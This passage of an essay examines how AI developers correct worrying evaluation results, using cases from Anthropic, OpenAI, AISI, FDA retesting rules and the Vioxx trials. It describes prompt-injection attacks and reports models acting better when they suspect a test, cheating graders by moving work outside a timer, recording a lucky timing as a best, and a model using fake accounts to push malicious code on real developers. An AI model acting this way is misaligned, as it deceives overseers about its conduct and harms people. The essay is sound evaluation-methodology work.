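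Suppose again that the prior is 0.3 and that 95% of models above the threshold reach the ceiling. If only 10% of models below the threshold do, a score at the ceiling raises the probability that the model is above the threshold to 0.80. A longer test with harder tasks could show whether the model is just above the threshold or far above it, which would help in choosing safeguards. Without that test, the probability is still 0.80, and not knowing how far above the threshold the model may be is, if anything, a reason for more caution.

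The ceiling can also be so low that models below the threshold reach it. A scale that stopped at 60 kilograms would be a poor way to find out who weighs more than 100, because most adults would send the needle to the end. If half the models below the threshold reach the ceiling, the same score raises the probability only to 0.45. In this case saturation does weaken a pass as evidence, because the tasks are too easy to separate models above the threshold from those below it.

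Anthropic seems to have meant the second kind, since it wrote that the test no longer clearly separated levels of capability near the threshold. A developer can check such a claim by looking at how models below the threshold score. In July, Anthropic published results on the new test for four models that it apparently considered below Tier 2. The highest score on either scenario was Opus 5's 26.0. If half of all such models reached the ceiling, there would be a 6% chance that none of these four did.

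That is weak evidence against the claim. The four models come from one company and resemble one another, so they are not four independent trials. A model only just short of Tier 2 might also score much higher than they did. It is also unclear how many of the last few points a model could earn in the simulation. Mythos 5.1 still fell 2.5 points short of the maximum on one scenario and 3.5 on the other. Anthropic could settle more of this by publishing which points the model missed and whether any model could have earned them.

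Applying this correction to the July result would not have hurt Anthropic. A ceiling does not distort the score of a model well below it, and a low score is more reassuring if the tasks are too easy. Of Anthropic's two reasons, only the simulated targets could have made Opus 5's result look worse.

### A mislabelled setting

In the same September card, Anthropic published a correction that did weaken a reassuring result. The result was for *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material a model will read, such as an email, hoping the model will follow them. Prompt injection tests measure how well a model resists attack rather than whether it has a dangerous capability, but a developer can correct either kind of test fairly or selectively.

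Anthropic measures this resistance with an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In one test, the attacker makes 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer. Anthropic reports the results with and without thinking, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Gray Swan discovered that the newest Claude models had been thinking in runs labelled "without thinking" for earlier cards, because a changed default switched thinking on whenever a tester left the setting blank.

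The share of attacks that succeeded, before any added safeguards, changed as follows:

| Model and setting | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| Opus 5, "without thinking" | 0.39% | 3.57% |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| Sonnet 5, "without thinking" | 6.04% | 4.86% |

For Opus 5 without thinking, the number of successful attacks rose from 11 to 100 in 2,800. In July, Anthropic had presented the lower figure as a large improvement on Opus 4.8, whose rate was 6.21%. The reduction from Opus 4.8 was 94% using the July figure and is 43% using the September one.

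The mislabelling may not account for the whole rise, because the September figures are also the first to include answers from an older model. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect requests about cybersecurity or biology and can pass them to the older model. For Opus 5, that model was Opus 4.8, which is easier to attack.

The other figures suggest that this second change did not cause most of the rise. It also applied to Opus 5 with thinking, which had the right label all along, and the success rate fell there. About 10% of requests to Claude Fable 5.1 in this test went to Opus 4.8. If the same share of Opus 5's requests went there, and attackers beat Opus 4.8 as often as they had in July, that would add only about 0.6 percentage points.

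A newly found mistake may not explain every change in a result. In the coding version of the test, the rate for Opus 5 "without thinking" rose from 0.41% to 3.61%, but most of that increase probably has little to do with the label. The rate with thinking also rose, from 0.56% to 2.68%, and Opus 4.8 had answered 57% of the requests that got a valid response.

This correction comes close to what the second mark requires. Anyone could establish the error from the settings without knowing the success rates. Anthropic applied the fix to all the affected models, which made Opus 5 look worse and Sonnet 5 slightly better. Anthropic explained the error, but the disclosure would have been clearer with the old figures printed beside the new ones. As it stands, a reader has to open both cards to see how much worse Opus 5's result became.

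### Models that suspect a test

Some evaluation flaws mostly affect reassuring results. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, and its developer may then wrongly conclude that it behaves well in general.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, rather than what it can do.

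Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among the limitations of its analysis, the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic also measures this awareness by examining models' internal states. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

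The 43% and the 96% don't contradict each other, because AISI counted cases in which the model only considered that it might be in a test. But neither figure shows how far to correct a good result. If a model notices a test but behaves as it would have anyway, its awareness hasn't biased the result. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

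How much a good result should reassure a developer depends heavily on how much knowing about the test changes the model's behaviour. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a model would misbehave in real use. A model that would not misbehave looks good in 95% of tests. One that would misbehave looks good in 20% of tests if it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and in 90% if it knows. A good result then lowers the probability of misbehaviour to 0.08 if the model suspected nothing, but only to 0.29 if it knew, so in that case the developer has learned almost nothing.

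One small experiment suggests that the effect has become large for at least one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. This line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

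On a wider set of such tasks, peralice first found that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated, and wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. But the model cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw. Overall, it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The author did the work in a couple of days, called it very tentative, and later withdrew the post's original title, which called the model paranoid. Even so, the work shows how a model can get a reassuring score by recognising a particular kind of test.

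As a rough illustration, suppose a model cheats in 7% of runs when it suspects a test and in 34% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, its developer will measure a cheating rate of about 8%, less than a quarter of its rate when unobserved. The true gap could be smaller, because telling a model about a test may affect it more than suspicion does, or larger, because the model may have had suspicions even in the runs without the extra line.

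In capability tests, the corresponding worry is *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does worse than it could. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, so awareness currently casts more doubt on tests of behaviour than on low capability scores. However, this kind of monitoring relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

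### When a model thinks nobody is real

A developer can also use a model's awareness to excuse bad behaviour, by arguing that the model did harm only because it believed nothing was at stake. An accident during one of AISI's own tests shows why this excuse should be treated with caution.

AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

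In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for AISI. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows that it thinks it is in a simulation.

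A developer that rejects this advice, and discounts a bad result because the model thought it was in a test, has to discount good results for the same reason. The two discounts need not be the same size. A model may behave worse than usual if it thinks nobody can get hurt, and better if it thinks somebody is grading its conduct. It can hold both beliefs in the same run, so the developer can't work out their combined effect by reasoning alone.

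Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI investigated the incident. According to XenoSpectrum, the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the newer models recognising the test. Both explanations predict the good result, so the result doesn't show which is right. An experiment like peralice's could help, with a developer running the same test with stronger and weaker hints that it is a test. If the rate of bad behaviour stays the same, awareness probably isn't producing the good score. If the rate rises as the hints get weaker, the highest rate is the best available estimate of how often the model behaves badly when unobserved. That estimate may still be too low, because a model can suspect a test without any hints.

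## Repeating the test after it has been repaired

The third mark of an honest correction is that the developer repeats the test after the flaw is fixed and reports the result, whatever it is. Arguments about the old result can continue indefinitely without producing a new one.

In spring 2026, Anthropic asked 18 of its staff whether its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance after three months of improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it suspected these numbers would fall if it talked the question through with the participants, as the numbers for Opus 4.6 had. It did not do so this time. Anthropic was right to leave the answers alone, and its suspicion may well be correct, but readers can't tell from the card. If Anthropic had clarified the question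 and asked all 18 people again, the numbers could have risen as well as fallen.

Repeating a test can leave a developer worse off than before it complained about the original. In the earlier example, a pass raised the probability of the capability from a prior of 0.2 to 0.61. Showing that the test was worthless returns the probability to 0.2, but no lower. To lower it further, the staff have to run a sound version, which the model has a 26% chance of passing. A pass would raise the probability to 0.69, higher than it was before anyone mentioned a flaw, and a fail would lower it to 0.03.

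A developer that sincerely believes a flaw caused the pass should expect the model to fail the repaired test, so it has less reason to fear a rerun than a developer that is making excuses. OpenAI took this risk with Astra, which also did well on the new test.

### Four kinds of repair

Some repairs give the result more opportunity than others to go against the person who proposed them.

Excluding trials gives it the least. Nobody observes anything new, and somebody decides which of the old observations count, usually after seeing them.

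Regrading old answers is stronger because a corrected key applies to all of them. In the story of the virus questions, the corrected key removed five points and added one. But regrading can correct only the marks, so it can't fix answers that were affected because the model had seen the questions before or lacked a tool it needed.

Rerunning a repaired test shows whether a system can still solve the affected problems. In its correction to BrowseComp, Anthropic reran the 11 affected problems with the team of agents, which still solved 8. It marked the single agent's three flagged answers wrong without a rerun, which assumed that the agent would have failed all three. At the team's success rate, it would have got about two of them right.

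A rerun keeps every assumption that the repair didn't change. If one of those assumptions is in dispute, such as whether people simulated by a model react as real people would, the developer needs a new test of it. This is the strongest repair, because it tests the explanation for the worrying result.

The right repair depends on the flaw and isn't always the strongest one available. If the only fault is eight wrong entries in an answer key, regrading the existing answers fixes it completely, and rerunning the test would mostly add random variation to the score. The developer should be able to explain why the repair it chose fixes the flaw it found.

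### Trials left out of the score

Anthropic excluded some trials when it tested Mythos Preview on research tasks. In one task, the model had to speed up code for training a language model. It noticed a function that ran outside the timer and moved the real work there, so the timed part only looked up the answer. In a forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained its program on them. Anthropic had not seen either trick before in these tests.

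Anthropic uses software to check every transcript for cheating, refusals, and problems with the tools or the environment. It left out every trial that failed this check, and people reviewed every trial with a top score. There is a good case for leaving those trials out. A program that hides its work from the timer hasn't become faster, and anyone can see the trick in the transcript without knowing the score. Refusals and broken tools usually lower scores, so dropping those trials can also make a model look more capable.

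To judge an exclusion, a reader needs to know the rule for dropping trials, how many trials it removed, and the score with and without them. Anthropic's note on the exclusions outlines the rule but doesn't give the number of trials removed or the scores with them included.

The number of attempts in which the model cheated matters because nobody knows how it would have done in them without cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, cheats in four, and succeeds honestly in three of the other six. Leaving out the four gives a success rate of 50%. Counting them as failures gives 30%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. The 50% is right only if the model would have done as well in the four as in the six. It may have cheated because it was stuck, which would make 50% too high, or to save effort on something it could have done anyway, which would make 50% too low. If the model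 had cheated in four attempts out of 400, the way they were counted would hardly matter.

The exclusions mattered little here, because Mythos Preview passed both marks without the flagged trials. It sped up the training code 52-fold on average, against 34-fold for Opus 4.6 and a mark of 4. Its forecasting error was 4.55, below the mark of 5.3 that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic also said that it did not use these scores to decide whether the model had crossed its threshold, since recent models had passed nearly all the marks. If the exclusions had moved a model from above a mark to below it, the missing figures would have been a serious omission. Anthropic could also have closed the two loopholes and rerun the tasks to show how the model performed without them.

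Anthropic did rerun the tests on Opus 4.6 after fixing another fault. The software had been limiting models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time (a token is a word or part of one), even those that could handle a million. The limit could have held back Opus 4.6, so the fix was more likely to raise its scores than to lower them. Anthropic published the updated scores and said that they did not change its earlier conclusions, but it did not mark which scores had changed. Two of the published scores, the 190-fold speedup on one task and the 0.612 on a set of research tasks, are the same as in February.

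### Running the test until it comes out right

The Mythos Preview card also describes a bad way to repeat a measurement. A user asked the model to make some code run faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a better time. It recorded a stray 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although in its notes it had given the typical time as about 7.58 and described the method as "same code, lucky measurement".

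People can, without noticing, rerun a capability test until they get the result they want, because each rerun may have its own respectable reason. Someone wants to try another prompt, or thinks the server was slow. The team with the launch date reran its virus questions with different settings and the model passed again, but the team would probably have stopped if the model had failed.

Suppose a model whose true ability is above the line scores above it in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that five runs all score above the line is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So there is a 67% chance of at least one score below the line, and a team can report only that one. With ten runs, the chance of at least one score below the line is 89%.

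How much the low score means depends on the runs that came before it. Suppose also that a model below the line scores above it in 20% of runs, and that a reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that the model is above it:

| What the reader learns | Probability that the model is above the line |
|---|---|
| The team ran the test once, and the score was low | 0.20 |
| The team was ready to run it up to five times, and stopped at a low score | 0.40 |
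| The team ran it five times, and only the last score was low | 0.98 |

A team that reports only its fifth score invites the reader to conclude 0.20 when its own records support 0.98.

Taking the best of several runs is more defensible when the question is what a model can do at all, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. That is partly why Anthropic reports the best speedup on some tasks. When runs of a dangerous capability test give different results, the passes usually deserve more attention than the failures, unless a lucky guess could have produced them.

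### What a drug maker has to do with a failed test

Drug makers face the same temptation. Before a company sells a batch of tablets, it tests a sample, which must typically contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled dose per tablet. Good batches sometimes fail by chance. Some companies retested any failed batch until it passed and then ignored the failure, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls "testing into compliance".

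Judge Alfred Wolin ruled on such practices in 1993 in *United States v. Barr Laboratories*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. The government argued that a batch failed whenever a single result fell outside the limits. Barr, a drug manufacturer, did not count a failure until more testing had confirmed it.

Wolin thought the government's position extreme, since it would condemn a million tablets because of one. But he also ruled that a company can't respond to a failing result mainly by retesting. It first has to look for a cause in the analyst's notebook, the calculations and the instrument, though he accepted that it will not always find one. If it retests, its written procedure must set a point at which testing ends, and the company must reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory at that point.

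He was reluctant to say how many passes outweigh an unexplained failure, but noted that three out of four or five out of six would not be enough, and that seven out of eight might be. His figures are reasonable. A batch that fails half its tests will still pass three retests in a row 12.5% of the time, but will pass seven in a row less than 1% of the time.

The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a revision of its 2006 guidance, isn't binding, although many of the regulations it explains are. A company may void a failing result only if it has observed and documented an event during the test that can reasonably be judged the cause. The laboratory should keep the solutions it tested so that staff can check for suspected errors. If they think the instrument malfunctioned, for example, they can inject the same solution again. When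 they find a clear error, the retest replaces the original result, but the original stays on file with an explanation.

If no error is found, the failing result stands, and the company has to weigh it alongside any later passes. The company sets the maximum number of retests beforehand and may not change it because of the retest results. Preferably, a second analyst carries out the retests.

The company also may not average a failing result with its retests to get a passing one. The average can hide what the individual results show. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, which is just inside the limits, but the two retests tend to confirm that the first result was right. Results of 80, 85 and 105 have the same average but suggest that the measurements are unreliable.

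The guidance does let a company release a batch after an unexplained failure. In its example, the first result is 89.5, seven retests are all close to 99, and neither the production records nor the other tests show anything wrong. Seven of the eight results pass, the same proportion that Wolin had thought might be enough. The company still has to keep the 89.5 on record and err on the side of caution.

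### Which parts carry over to AI

An AI developer could adopt much of this now by voiding a result only for a documented cause, setting the number of reruns beforehand and publishing every run. Under such a rule, the launch-date team could have corrected the eight wrong entries but not set the test aside. When a company confirms a failure, the FDA also expects it to investigate other batches that may share the problem, including those already on sale. This is similar to regrading last year's model.

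The rule about documented causes works less well when the complaint is about what the test measures. Drug makers have to show that a method works before they rely on it, so they have little excuse for discovering afterwards that it doesn't measure the dose. AI developers can rarely do the same, because they have few known dangerous models on which to try their tests. Anthropic's objection that its influence campaigns had only simulated targets applied to every run from the start, unlike an event that spoils one run. Such an objection can be right, and it is a reason to build a better test, but it doesn't void the result in the meantime.

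When a laboratory tests a well-mixed sample several times, most of the variation in the results comes from the measuring. But when an AI model succeeds in some runs and fails in others, part of the variation comes from the model, and users will see it too. The FDA has a separate rule for tests of whether every tablet in a batch contains the same dose. Those tests are meant to detect variation, so a company can't dismiss an odd tablet as an outlier or hide it in an average. That rule is the better one for AI, because a model that writes a working attack in only one run out of ten is still capable of writing one.

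The FDA's procedure is a kind of selective scrutiny, since it requires drug makers to investigate failing results but not passing ones, though the FDA says a pass near the lower limit should also raise concern. A drug maker may search its failing results for flaws as hard as it likes, but the procedure strictly limits what it can do with the flaws it finds.

Strict rules may also discourage testing. Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented*, a trade report on the reaction to the Barr ruling, quotes a former FDA official, Joel Davis, who warned that companies might "back off" from tests they didn't have to run, for fear of how inspectors would read the results. The risk is greater in AI, where developers choose most of their own tests. A developer that knows it can never set aside a bad score may choose not to run the test. The rule is therefore least likely to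 discourage tests that a developer has to run anyway or has publicly promised to run.

### Did naproxen protect the heart?

People sometimes agree on the data but disagree about an assumption needed to interpret them. This happened with rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999.

Merck hoped to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older drug, naproxen. Rofecoxib halved the rate of serious stomach problems. But 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. The paper described this as a lower rate on naproxen rather than a higher rate on rofecoxib.

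Nobody in the VIGOR trial took a placebo, so rofecoxib might have caused heart attacks, or naproxen might have prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, which was plausible. In *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001) pointed out that naproxen stops blood platelets from clumping almost exactly as well as low-dose aspirin does, and that a related drug had cut heart attacks by 70% in one study. They thought VIGOR alone could not settle the matter.

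Naproxen's suggested protective effect also had to be large enough to explain the difference in heart attacks. On the full count, 20 patients on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen had heart attacks, and the two groups had taken their drugs for almost exactly the same total time. If rofecoxib was harmless, one would expect 20 heart attacks in the naproxen group without naproxen, so the drug must have prevented 16 of them, or 80%. With so few cases, the true ratio could have been much smaller than five to one. But even at the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, a ratio of 1.68, naproxen would have had to prevent about 40% of heart attacks.

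The best later estimate of naproxen's protective effect was far lower. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) pooled 11 observational studies and found that people who took naproxen had about 14% fewer heart attacks. If naproxen had only that effect and rofecoxib had none, a split as uneven as 20 heart attacks to 4 would occur by chance in about one trial in 400.

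VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee and his colleagues used placebo data from earlier aspirin trials. The annual heart attack rate was 0.74% on rofecoxib in VIGOR and 0.52% on placebo in the aspirin trials. They admitted that the comparison was weak, because rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk. They called for a new trial to measure the danger to the heart.

*Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that Merck never ran a trial designed to find out whether Vioxx carried a cardiovascular risk. In May 2001, the company issued a press release that reaffirmed the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety", and it spent more than $100 million a year on advertising to the public. When observational studies found a risk, Merck replied that they were flawed and that only randomised trials could answer the question. The FDA could have demanded such a trial, but it only had Merck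 add precautions to the label in April 2002. More than 80 million people took the drug.

The answer came from a trial designed to test whether rofecoxib prevents growths in the bowel, reported by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. In the trial, called APPROVe, 1,287 people took rofecoxib and 1,299 took a placebo. Blood clots caused heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, which is 1.92 times the rate after allowing for the time they were in the trial. There were 21 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 9 on placebo. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because the comparison group took a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial on 30 September 2004, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib (Vioxx) the same day.

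Topol says the risk was discovered only by chance. Bresalier and colleagues, some of whom worked for Merck, say heart monitoring was part of a planned safety assessment. Both may be true, since the company did plan to count heart attacks, but in a trial it had designed to study the bowel.

APPROVe did not rule out a benefit from naproxen. The rate of heart attacks on rofecoxib was about 2.5 times the rate on placebo, half the ratio in VIGOR, so naproxen may account for some of the difference. But patients in VIGOR took twice the dose of rofecoxib, and chance could easily explain the gap between the ratios. Another trial, ADAPT, compared naproxen with a placebo, but Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, argued that the researchers had stopped it early in a way that made the data impossible to interpret reliably. In 2000, Merck had good reason to discount the VIGOR result somewhat, but not entirely.

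Merck could also have known about the risk of heart attacks sooner. Jüni and colleagues pooled the randomised trials in order of date and found that, by the end of 2000, patients on rofecoxib already had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients on other drugs or placebo (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. Bresalier and colleagues were less sure the earlier evidence was clear, citing pooled analyses that had found no significant difference between rofecoxib and placebo.

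### Three heart attacks after the cut-off

VIGOR also shows why it matters to report a result both ways. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) announced that the VIGOR paper in their journal had left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. They had obtained a memorandum showing that at least two of the paper's authors knew of these heart attacks in July 2000, more than four months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was submitted.

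According to CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, Merck replied that the three heart attacks had occurred after a cut-off date fixed in advance and so did not belong in the main analysis. Researchers who wrote the paper also defended it in a letter to the editors. CMAJ's timeline shows that Merck reported the three cases to the FDA in August 2000, so it had not hidden them from the regulator.

The reply has some merit. A cut-off fixed in advance prevents researchers from stopping the count when it suits them, and it would be odd to praise such rules only when they produce bad news. But the rule governed the main analysis, and it did not stop the authors from adding a sentence with the later cases. Including those cases raises the count from 17 against 4 to 20 against 4, and the protection that naproxen would have had to provide from 76% to 80%, which hardly changes the argument about naproxen.

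The omission mattered more for patients with no history of heart disease or stroke, and so no established need for aspirin. The paper reported no significant difference between the two drugs in this group, which would have reassured most doctors. Without the three omitted heart attacks, the group had 9 on one drug and 4 on the other; with them, it had 12 and 4. Even the larger difference could be due to chance, but the editors called the paper's contrast between the two kinds of patient misleading.

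### When the model has changed

Developers can object that repairing and repeating a test takes time, and that they may have trained the model further by then. In that case, the new score would reflect both the repair and the additional training.

They can separate the two by testing both versions of the model on both versions of the test. Suppose a model scores 64 on a test with a line at 62. The developer says that the test was flawed, repairs it, and reports that the model now scores 57. The full results might look like this:

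| | Original test | Repaired test |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the model | 64 | 63 |
| Later version of the model | 58 | 57 |

The repair lowered the score by one point, and the extra training lowered it by six. The earlier version is still above the threshold on the repaired test, so the flaw did not produce the worrying result. The developer may be right to release the later version, but it should explain that the model changed and stop blaming the test. It should also find out why the extra training lowered the score, because a model that has only learned to refuse such questions may be as capable as before.

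Developers usually have what they need to repeat a repaired test. Anthropic keeps *snapshots*, copies of a model saved at different points in training, and reports some results from early ones. Early versions also matter because staff may already be using them. Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company published the model's system card.

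The time a rerun takes varies a great deal. Anthropic gave the model eight attempts of up to two hours each in its test of designing RNA sequences, so a rerun would take about a day. A trial with human participants can take weeks, and building a realistic test of an influence campaign could take much longer. If the developer has to decide before the rerun is finished, it can publish the first result, the suspected flaw and the date of the rerun, and let the first result stand until the rerun is done, just as a drug maker in the same position holds the batch.

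## The order of result, correction and deployment decision

Three dates matter when a developer corrects a worrying result: the day somebody recorded the flaw, the day the staff saw the result, and the day the company decided what to do with the model. The fourth proposed mark of an honest correction is that somebody found the flaw before the staff saw the result, or at least before the company made its decision. In the story of the virus questions, the virologists began checking before there was a score, while the team with the launch date began only after seeing one.

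Outsiders can seldom check the order of the result, the correction and the deployment decision. A system card comes out with the model, so its readers learn of all three on the same day.

### What each order shows

| Order of events | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| Flaw, result, decision | Nobody picked the flaw to suit the result, and the correction could have informed the decision |
| Result, flaw, decision | The correction could have informed the decision, but the result may have prompted the search for a flaw |
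| Result, decision, flaw | The correction can't have been a reason for the decision |
| Decision before result | The result can't have been a reason for the decision, so correcting it can't have been one either |

A flaw recorded before the result is the most credible, but only if the record is specific. Otherwise, a developer could record many vague doubts about every test and later cite whichever one supports the correction it wants. A useful entry would be "The grader accepts some designs that would never work, which probably adds two to five points." An entry such as "The test may not reflect real conditions" applies to every test, so recording it beforehand doesn't make a later correction more credible.

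Corrections made between the result and the deployment decision are harder to judge. The model is finished, customers are waiting, and the company has the most to gain from a lower score. But many honest corrections are also made in this period, because a strange score often prompts people to look for errors.

If a company released a model after getting a concerning evaluation result and found the flaw in the evaluation a month later, it must have had some other reason for the release, and readers should ask what that was.

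Sometimes the deployment decision comes before both the result and the correction. A launch date that nobody was ever going to move is a decision of this kind, regardless of how it is documented later.

### Does correcting in time show honesty?

The second half of the fourth mark, that a correction should at any rate come before the decision, seems to rest on three premises:

1. A correction can be a reason for a decision only if it came first.
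2. If it came first, it was a reason for the decision.
3. Developers who correct a result before deciding are honest, and those who correct it afterwards are making excuses.

The first premise is true but hard to apply, because companies often decide gradually. A signature may record a decision that everyone has treated as settled for weeks.

The second is false for the same reason. The launch-date team found its eight errors in time, but if the model would have been released on the planned day anyway, the errors only supplied a justification. To check for this, a reviewer can ask what the company would have done if the search had found nothing.

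The third premise fails in both directions. Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores a month after releasing the model, and the mislabelled prompt injection settings were discovered after the July card had described the figures favourably. Both corrections came too late to affect a release and made a model look worse, and there is no reason to think either was dishonest.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains a late correction that made a model look less dangerous. OpenAI had earlier reported that its model o3 scored 43% on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, just above the median expert's 42%. After further work to remove contamination, OpenAI put o3 below the experts. In the same document, it adopted stricter biology safeguards for the new model rather than using o3's lower score as a reason to relax.

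A correction that arrives in time can still look rushed. Anthropic followed up with five participants in the Opus 4.6 staff survey after seeing their answers and before reaching its conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, wondered whether this amounted to reminding them how important it was not to say yes. METR found no reason to expect strong pressure, and the timing doesn't show which of them is right.

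A correction made between the result and the deployment decision may count against the developer. Suppose half of all corrections to evaluations with worrying results are honest and half are motivated. Honest corrections happen whenever somebody notices a mistake, say 20% before the result, 30% between the result and the decision, and 50% after the decision. Motivated corrections can't come before the result and are most useful before the decision, so suppose 90% fall between the two and 10% come after the decision. Then only a quarter of the corrections made between the result and the decision would be honest, compared with five sixths of those made after the decision.

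These figures are invented, and a smaller share of the second group would be honest if companies often searched for flaws to defend a decision that critics had attacked. If 40% of motivated corrections came after the decision, only 56% of all corrections made after it would be honest. But it is hard to find plausible figures that would justify trusting a correction more because it arrived just in time for the decision. Only the first half of the fourth mark passes this test.

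### Choices that follow the data

The order of the result and the correction would matter less if people could just decide to ignore the score. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken explained in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) why this is difficult. Even a researcher who runs only one analysis, and has no intention of cheating, can be misled when she would have chosen a different analysis if the data had been different.

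"The Garden of Forking Paths" gives the example of a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics problem depending on whether it is about health care or the military. She finds the effect only among men, and can think of a good reason why men would respond more strongly. She would also have found a good reason if the effect had appeared only among women. Although she ran one test, several other results would also have fitted her theory, and her statistics don't allow for that.

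An evaluation team faces similar choices about how to count refusals, timeouts, half-right answers, cheating and broken tools. With two defensible options for each of the five, there are 32 versions of the score. The team can reach a biased score without trying them all if it settles each question as it comes up, with the score in view, and finds the more convenient option slightly more natural each time.

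The choice of scoring method can make a large difference to a result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, flattery of users and needless refusals, and used an AI judge to decide whether an answer was a refusal. A program that looked for certain keywords would also have sounded reasonable in a summary, but it would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

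### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, data exclusion rules and planned analysis in a dated document before collecting any results. Gringras calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The 2026 study was preregistered, but it measured model behavior rather than dangerous capabilities.

It also shows how much can go wrong after a careful start. The registered questions for measuring flattery turned out to test factual knowledge, such as whether the model uses a particular component of neural networks. Gringras registered an addendum with suitable questions and kept the old ones as a comparison. A bug in the program that extracted answers also produced a false gap of 48 percentage points. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw answers next to their scores.

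The paper lists nine departures from the plan, four of which Gringras later corrected by doing what the plan required. The others include a different statistical model, an extra AI model, and a configuration error that limited some answers to half the planned length. The plan did not prevent these departures, but readers can see what changed and judge whether it mattered. They can also see which predictions failed. Gringras had expected that none of the software setups would affect truthfulness, but one that split each question among copies of the model lowered the score by 19.3 points.

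Researchers in other fields are often less open. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans. Two had followed the plan completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. Ben Goldacre's COMPare project checked 67 clinical trials in leading medical journals against their registered outcomes and found discrepancies in 58 that called for a letter to the journal. Many of the changes may have been sensible, but a reader who trusted the word "preregistered" would not have known about them. A plan therefore gives little protection unless somebody compares it with the report.

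Anthropic's first policy relied on prespecified evaluations, a requirement it dropped in October 2024. In the change log for the February 2026 version of its current policy, Anthropic explains that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This is a good reason not to fix a test for years, but a weaker argument against writing a plan the week before a test and listing every later change beside it, as Gringras did.

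### Hiding the result

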